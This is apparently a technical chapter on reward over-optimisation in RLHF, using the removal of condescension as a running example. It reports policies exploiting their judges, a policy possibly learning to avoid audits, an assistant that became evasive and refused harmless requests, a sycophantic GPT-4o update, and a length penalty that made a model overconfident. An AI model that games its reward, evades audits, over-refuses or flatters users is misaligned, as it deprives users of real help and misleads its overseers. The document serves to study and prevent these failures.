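A stronger KL penalty can limit over-optimisation, but it seems to work mainly by stopping the policy sooner. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the judge's score but did not improve true quality. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Bai and colleagues used such a small penalty that they thought it might be unnecessary. Wang, Du and colleagues saw quality fall 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a penalty weight of 0.001, but no more than 0.007 with weights of 0.01 and 0.05. Some penalty is still worthwhile because it keeps the policy from giving everyone the same answer.

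Early stopping has a practical advantage over tuning the penalty because one run produces many checkpoints to choose from, whereas comparing five penalty weights takes five runs. The choice should rest on human comparisons, since the checkpoint with the highest judge score may come well after output quality has peaked.

An *ensemble* combines several judges, for example by using the lowest of their scores. If one judge gives a string of apologies a 5 and another gives it a −1, the ensemble's score is −1, so the policy isn't rewarded for apologising. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) summarises earlier research by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it.

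Taking the lowest score doesn't help when a judge underrates a good answer. Judge A, from the earlier example, scores the clean 250-word payslip answer at 0, and Judge B, which also penalises length, scores it at −2.5. Both score the answer with 2 condescending remarks at −2. The clean answer's lowest score is therefore −2.5 and the condescending answer's is −2, so the ensemble picks the condescending one. Averaging would pick the clean answer, which scores −1.25 against −2. Judges trained only on bad answers may disagree on clean answers in particular, so taking the lowest score could work against the aim of the training.

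The latest test of ensembles had discouraging results. Wang, Du and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores from judges built on different models. AI graders preferred its final answers to the starting model's in 61.4% of comparisons, versus 66.6% for a policy trained with one judge. Its answers also grew to an average of 728 tokens. A policy trained with a simple length penalty did slightly worse, at 60.4%. Both results come from only two training runs.

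*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the judge itself cautious by training it to give low scores to the answers that a policy selects for their high scores. The paper warns that too much pessimism makes the judge underrate good policies, so that training excludes them. This risk seems greater when removing condescension, because the policy has to reach answers that the judge has never seen.

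Other methods adjust the judge to the policy during training. Huang and colleagues give the judge the policy's internal activations as well as its text, and retrain a small part of the judge after every step. This raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2–8.0% over ordinary reinforcement learning, with little extra computation.

The method needs no new labels because it uses the judge's highest- and lowest-scored answers as the winner and loser of a new preference pair. If the judge gives its top score to a string of apologies, training on that pair reinforces the mistake. When the judge reads the activations of a changing policy, the policy can affect its score through those activations as well as through its text. Prasad and colleagues avoided this by using a frozen copy.

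In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) paused training, picked the 2,000 old human-labelled preference pairs whose style was most similar to the policy's current answers, and retrained the judge on those. They tried four ways of choosing pairs and compared the resulting policies with one whose judge had learned from 75,000 pairs. After one round, the new policies won only 36–40% of the comparisons. After a second, two won 55% and the other two won 41%. The policy was GPT-2 medium, a very small model, and another AI graded the answers.

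Matching on style suits this problem and takes few resources. But once the policy's answers are cleaner than anything in the old data, no old pair resembles them closely, so the judge needs new rankings.

### Ranking the new answers and retraining

Bai and colleagues renewed their judges and policies roughly once a week, in a repeated cycle:

1. They trained the best policy they could with the current judge.
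2. Crowdworkers talked to that policy and compared its answers.
3. The researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new judge.
4. They trained a new policy against the new judge, instead of continuing with the old policy.

The cycle replaces one long extrapolation with several short ones. The first ranking of payslip answers covers those with 2 to 5 condescending remarks. If the policy then writes answers with 0 to 3, raters can rank those, and the next judge learns directly from answers with no such remarks. Raters also see what the old judge overrated. If strings of apologies have become common, raters will rank them at the bottom, and the new judge can learn to do the same.

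Some of the new comparisons should pair a new answer with an old one. Otherwise, the rankings order the new answers and the old answers separately, and a judge could fit both rankings and still score the new answers below the old ones.

Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this cycle to earlier ones. But the renewed judge had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test. They trained one judge on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the early models, and another on the same number split equally between early models, best-of-n systems and policies trained by reinforcement learning. They then trained one policy against each judge with identical settings, for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data judge, so the improvement didn't depend on having more labels.

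Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much renewal should help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new judge for each, the total gain becomes:

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Renewing the judge therefore adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, the gain is 5.0 after one round, 12.0 after four and 18.9 after sixteen, so each extra round adds less. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. This seems optimistic for removing a style, because cleaner answers are harder for a judge to tell apart. Wang, Du and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi in which repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation, but by less each time.

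Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, so four samples for the payslip prompt may be nearly identical and give raters little to compare. Bai and colleagues partly solved this by collecting answers from several checkpoints and several rounds at the same time, which also let them compare the checkpoints.

New rankings can't correct errors that the raters share with the judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. If raters don't recognise a subtle form of condescension, answers that contain it will pass as clean in every round. A precaution that takes little effort is to have someone who didn't write the guidelines read a sample of highly ranked answers from each round.

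### Auditing answers while the policy trains

Between rounds, a developer can also check individual answers and use the results in training. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this with their two stronger judges as auditors. They audited each answer with a fixed probability and replaced the ordinary judge's score for audited answers with the stronger judges' score. They then subtracted a penalty if the ordinary judge had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance. They made the penalty smaller when audits were more frequent, to keep the expected penalty the same.

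| Share of answers audited | Relative size of fine | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% at first, chosen by disagreement between two judges | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, probably partly because a few heavily penalised answers dominated the updates when audits were rare. At 5%, replacing the score without adding a penalty gave 68.0%, so the penalty seems to have mattered more than the better score.

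Auditing the answers on which two judges disagreed gave the highest win rate, but the share of answers audited grew from 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Each audit produced about as much improvement as a random one. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, which may mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, although the difference from random audits could be chance. Random audits are simpler and keep the amount of auditing predictable.

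That cost largely rules out human auditors. A run like this one produces about 307,000 answers, so auditing 5% means more than 15,000 checks. A strong AI grader could do them for less than $160 by Lambert's estimate, if it recognises condescension reliably. The experiment also used policies with only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that a check on the judge can become misleading because the policy has improved. Suppose a good payslip answer must be both respectful and useful, and a developer tests the judge of condescension by how often it scores a good answer above a failed one. If q is the share of failed answers that are already respectful, the result is:

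measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on condescending failures + q × accuracy on respectful failures

A perfect judge of condescension has an accuracy of 100% when the failure is condescending and 50% when it is respectful but useless, because a respectful failure is no more condescending than a useful answer. If q is the share of failures that are respectful, the judge's measured accuracy is 1 − q/2. It scores 90% if 20% of the failures are respectful before training. If 96% are respectful afterwards, the same perfect judge scores 52%, which is close to guessing.

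Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on school maths problems that required a particular answer format. As the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, the format judge's measured accuracy fell from 92% to 51%, although it still distinguished badly formatted answers from successful ones 99.5% of the time. The same test can favour a worse judge. In an experiment with emotions in text, a judge that mixed two criteria scored 68% on the overall test, compared with 44% for a specialist, but on the specialist's own task it scored 57%, compared with the specialist's 68%.

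A developer who trusts the misleading result may damage the judge by retraining it on the policy's latest answers. If the new labels record overall success, the judge starts learning to detect usefulness instead of condescension. Even with the right labels, an improved policy provides few condescending answers to learn from. In the same paper's tests on electrocardiogram data, retraining on labels for overall success made judges worse at their own task on answers that didn't come from the current policy. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this.

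Each retraining set should therefore keep many of the original condescending answers, as the mixture used by Bai and colleagues would. A judge retrained on mostly clean answers might lose the ability to recognise condescension, and the reward would no longer stop the policy from becoming condescending again. A fixed test set of original condescending answers, labelled only for condescension, can show whether the judge itself has got worse.

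## Checking what replaced the unwanted style before release

A policy that stops talking down to people could write plain explanations instead, but it could also write refusals, strings of compliments or answers that sound more certain than they should. A test that only counts condescending remarks would pass all of these, so developers have to check separately for what replaced the condescension.

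### How a harmless assistant became evasive

The clearest case is the helpful and harmless assistant that Bai and colleagues trained in 2022. At each turn, the crowdworkers who baited the model picked the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. The researchers chose this design to let workers trick the model as thoroughly as possible, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour.

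As a result, the conversations tended to get worse with every turn, and after the first turn the data contained almost no thoughtful replies to harmful requests.

Many of the policies trained at that stage answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy.

Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. A policy can probably get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that", which only requires recognising that a request is harmful. Being helpful is harder to learn because it requires knowing something about the subject. The two goals also conflicted in the judges, as a judge trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at the other.

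More data of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem, because if a refusal counts as the least harmful answer, a policy that always refuses has nothing left to learn from such data. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that acts more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. A judge can learn to reward such replies only if raters see some and rank them above refusals.

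Their partial fix was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This made the policies more useful, but traces of the old behaviour remained. It changed the balance between the two goals but didn't train the judge to recognise a better reply to a harmful request. Updating the judge each week didn't do this either, because the comparisons collected from the newer policies were all about helpfulness. Of the roughly 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 used answers from the initial model.

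For future work, the researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer instead of the worst. They had already noticed that workers who were trying to provoke harmful answers sometimes got confused and made mistakes when they also had to pick the least harmful one. It may be easier to have one person write the provocative messages and another rank the answers.

The same thing could happen with condescension. If raters only mark which answer is more condescending, "Please ask your payroll department" beats a good explanation with one slightly patronising phrase.

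### Replacing refusals with explanations

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues tried to train an assistant that was harmless but never evasive. Their earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers in their ratings. They wanted the new assistant to engage with such requests and explain its objections.

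The model trained on AI labels was almost never evasive. The researchers also changed the test by telling crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained the problem over one that avoided it when both were equally harmless.

This instruction exposed a fault in the model trained on the older human labels. Its harmlessness ratings fell late in training, and the researchers suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive. They would probably have missed this if they had asked only which answer was less harmful, because refusals do well on that question. The instructions for a release test therefore need to mention the styles likely to replace the unwanted one.

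Too much training gave the new assistant a different bad style. Some versions became overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests. Others added stock reassurance to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In one example, when a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model clearly rejected the idea, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

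A developer who is removing condescension should also check for comfort that nobody asked for, since it can itself be condescending. A judge trained on open sneers might score it as free of condescension. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and the answers seemed to improve, but they judged this by reading samples and didn't measure it.

### How a length penalty made a model overconfident

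Developers often correct a judge for one bias at a time, for example by subtracting points for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that the policy may then exploit a different bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter judge from the Skywork family. The reward was:

reward = judge's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

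The experiment used three length-penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8), with four random seeds for each. At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens longer loses 2.7 points, so it needs a judge score at least 2.7 points higher to offset the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 2.7 points higher than another has a 94% chance of being preferred.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
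|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident while getting fewer trivia questions right. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, didn't change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

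Runs without the length penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" adds tokens, and judges already tend to prefer confident answers. It is less clear why accuracy fell on open questions but not on multiple-choice ones. The experiment covers one small model and one judge, so the size of the effect could differ considerably with other models or judges.

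Flattery didn't change significantly in this experiment, although the researchers had some reason to expect that it might. They also analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after correcting for the model and the prompt. Agreeing with someone takes fewer words than explaining why they are wrong, so a reward for brevity could also favour flattery.

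The payslip judge has the same weakness. Suppose a developer notices that it gives short answers higher scores and adds a bonus for length. The policy might write longer explanations, or it might pad its answers with praise for the user's question.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a corrected judge on a fixed set of answers collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can always show whether a correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or did more harm than good. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

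A small example shows why. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of three features, each with a standard deviation of 1:

score = length + flattery + accuracy

In a simple example, true quality depends only on accuracy, but the judge's score is the sum of length, flattery and accuracy. The developer removes length from the score, which leaves flattery and accuracy. The correction looks flawless on the fixed test set, where the three features are unrelated.

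The effect on the policy depends on how the features are related in the reference model's answers. At β = 1, rewarding length raises the policy's average length by 1 and changes the average of every other feature by its correlation with length. Removing the reward reverses these changes. Four different reference models then give four different results:

| Correlation of length with flattery | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in flattery | Change in accuracy | Result |
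|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more flattering |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias replaced |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrected |

All four rows use the same judge, correction and test set, so their test-set scores are identical. The proof uses this construction but reverses the correlation between length and the second unwanted feature, so that feature falls instead of rising. The paper's definition of substitution includes any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease. That is stricter than a release decision needs, because a developer wouldn't hold back a model for flattering people less.

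The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, that the scores are bounded, and that the features are distinct enough to vary separately. The example also uses bell-shaped distributions and simple sums, but Lamparth and colleagues say these only make the calculation easier.

The most important assumption is that the test answers are distributed differently from the reference model's. If they come from the reference model and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each answer by e^(score/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. This is likely when a developer starts with a condescending model and wants to remove the condescension.

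The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not how often a correction that looks good on a test set fails in practice.

A second theorem states that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other features in answers from policies trained with and without the correction. This is close to true by definition, since the paper defines the outcomes by those measurements, but it is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure. The result covers only the features on the developer's list, so a policy could still have moved to a bias missing from the list.

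To see whether published corrections have this problem, the researchers retested one from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) on five judges. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But those correlations were calculated across answers to different prompts, while best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the judges now preferred shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before the correction. On school maths problems, the correction reduced one judge's best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

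Pooling answers to different questions can hide a judge's preference for shorter answers. Suppose a judge scores a 100-word answer about payslips 1 and a 200-word one 0, and scores a 200-word answer about chemotherapy 2 and a 300-word one 1. Across all four answers, length and score are uncorrelated. For each question, however, the longer answer scores one point lower, so the policy will learn to write shorter answers.

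Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the retests. One of those two was Fein and Lamparth's own method, which still improved quality for four of the five judges. Another twelve measured an improvement in the policy's answers but not the side effects they needed to check. The other thirteen didn't measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the length experiment.

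This doesn't mean that the 30 corrections failed. Some may have worked perfectly well, but their published results can't confirm it.

### Side effects on minority groups

Early attempts to remove toxic language from models also made the models worse at predicting harmless text, and average scores concealed that some kinds of harmless text were affected more than others. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) compared models' perplexity on different kinds of text before and after detoxification. Toxic text became substantially harder to predict, as intended. But one method, PPLM, also multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless text that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

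Stronger detoxification widened the gap. With another method, GeDi, perplexity on text with features of African-American English eventually rose to more than 400 times that on White-aligned English. Continuing to train to remove the last few toxic outputs may therefore cause most of the damage to the model's handling of African-American English.

Filtering the training data had a similar effect in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors about equally well, but afterwards it was worse on the text about women. Among ethnic groups, its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Testing the original model would therefore not have shown which group was most at risk.

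These studies are old, and they measured how well models predicted text rather than how they treated users. A 2024 audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found similar problems in a model's answers. The model, trained on data from Bai and colleagues, refused safe prompts about some ethnic groups far more often than safe prompts about young people. It was also small, so its refusal rates may not apply to current assistants.

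Removing condescension is probably riskiest for people whose messages resemble those that used to provoke it. Someone who writes in a second language or says they have never seen a payslip needs a basic explanation. If the training data often paired such messages with condescending answers, the policy may now give these people shorter explanations than everyone else. A developer can test this by rewriting the same question in several dialects and levels of fluency, then comparing how complete the answers are.

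### What OpenAI's tests missed

Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. Warmth is an obvious replacement for condescension, so this is a risk even when the training works as intended.

OpenAI released an update with this kind of problem on 25 April 2025. It made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

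The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward but 1.5 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 0.25 points. If their weight rises to 1, the flattering answer wins by 0.5 points.

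OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The user trial was no substitute for a sycophancy test, because people often like flattery, at least at first.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when other test results looked good.

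### A test of the trained policy's own answers

A release test should use answers from the policy the developer intends to release, generated with the system prompt and settings users will get. Testing the judge isn't enough, because the policy may write answers unlike any in the judge's test set. The reference model should answer the same prompts so the developer can see what changed.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. With the unwanted style, usefulness and refusals, that makes six measurements:

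| Measurement | How to take it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Condescension | People mark each answer against the written guidelines, without knowing which model wrote it | Remarks persist on some topics or take a subtler form |
| Usefulness | People choose the more useful of the old and new answers | The new policy wins less than half the time |
| Refusals | Count refusals and referrals elsewhere on harmless prompts | The count rises |
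| Length | Compare the old and new answers to each prompt | Explanations shrink, or padding appears |
| Confidence | Ask questions with known answers and have the model state how sure it is | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't |
| Flattery | Ask the same question with and without the user's own opinion | The answer moves toward the opinion |

Asking raters about condescension and usefulness separately is better than asking for one overall preference, where a gain on one can hide a loss on the other. Raters also need to know how to treat a polite but evasive answer.

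The quality score shouldn't come from the judge used in training or from a grader that applies the same criteria, since either could have the blind spot that the policy learned to exploit. A different AI grader can do much of the counting if people check a sample of its decisions.

The prompts should be new, and some should be written to provoke the old style, for instance by asking the same basic question three times. Some conversations should run for several turns, because a single-turn test wouldn't have shown that Bai and colleagues' assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation.

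#### How many prompts are enough

Suppose people compare the two policies' answers to 500 prompts and prefer the new policy's answer 56% of the time. The 95% interval is:

0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 500) = 0.56 ± 0.044

The true win rate is probably between 52% and 60%. The new policy is very likely better, but the improvement could be slight. If the result had been 50%, the interval would have run from about 46% to 54%, and the developer couldn't have ruled out a small loss of usefulness. Narrowing the margin to 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 prompts.

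Rare failures are harder to measure. Suppose raters find no condescension in 300 answers. A policy that is condescending 1% of the time would pass this test with a probability of about 5% (0.99^300), so the true rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, if the assistant answers 100,000 payslip questions a month, nearly 1,000 of its answers would be condescending. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 answers without a failure.

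Repeated answers to the same prompt don't count as separate trials. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues measured harmfulness with 256 answers to each of 64 prompts, or over 16,000 answers in total. This allows a precise comparison of training stages on those prompts. But even if 64 randomly chosen prompts never produced a bad answer, almost 5% of similar prompts could still produce one. For a release test, 3,000 different prompts with one answer each are more informative than 30 prompts with 100 answers each.

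Small side effects are easy to mistake for chance. Suppose the old policy refused 5 of 500 harmless prompts and the new one refuses 15. The increase is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.7, so refusals have probably become more common. The developer should read all 15 refusals to see what they share.

Taking six measurements also increases the risk of a false alarm. If each independently has a 5% chance of showing a problem that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%. Repeating a suspicious measurement on new prompts is better than raising the threshold for all six, which would reduce false alarms but also miss more real problems.

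If a developer tests ten checkpoints and releases the one with the best result, that result is probably too good, because the checkpoint was chosen partly by luck. Testing it again on prompts that weren't used to choose it gives a fairer figure.

#### Reading the answers

Measurements cover only the problems on the list, so several people should also read a few hundred answers without a checklist and describe anything that seems odd. They might notice that every explanation now begins with the same apology, or that the assistant praises people for asking about their payslips. If several readers report the same oddity, the developer can count how often it appears in each policy's answers.

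The developer should decide before the test which results would stop the release. For example, it might require no condescension in 3,000 answers, a usefulness interval that stays above 48%, and no confirmed increase in refusals or flattery. It should also decide in advance what to do if the numbers are good but the readers are uneasy. OpenAI had to make that decision just before a launch and, with favourable test results, chose to go ahead.
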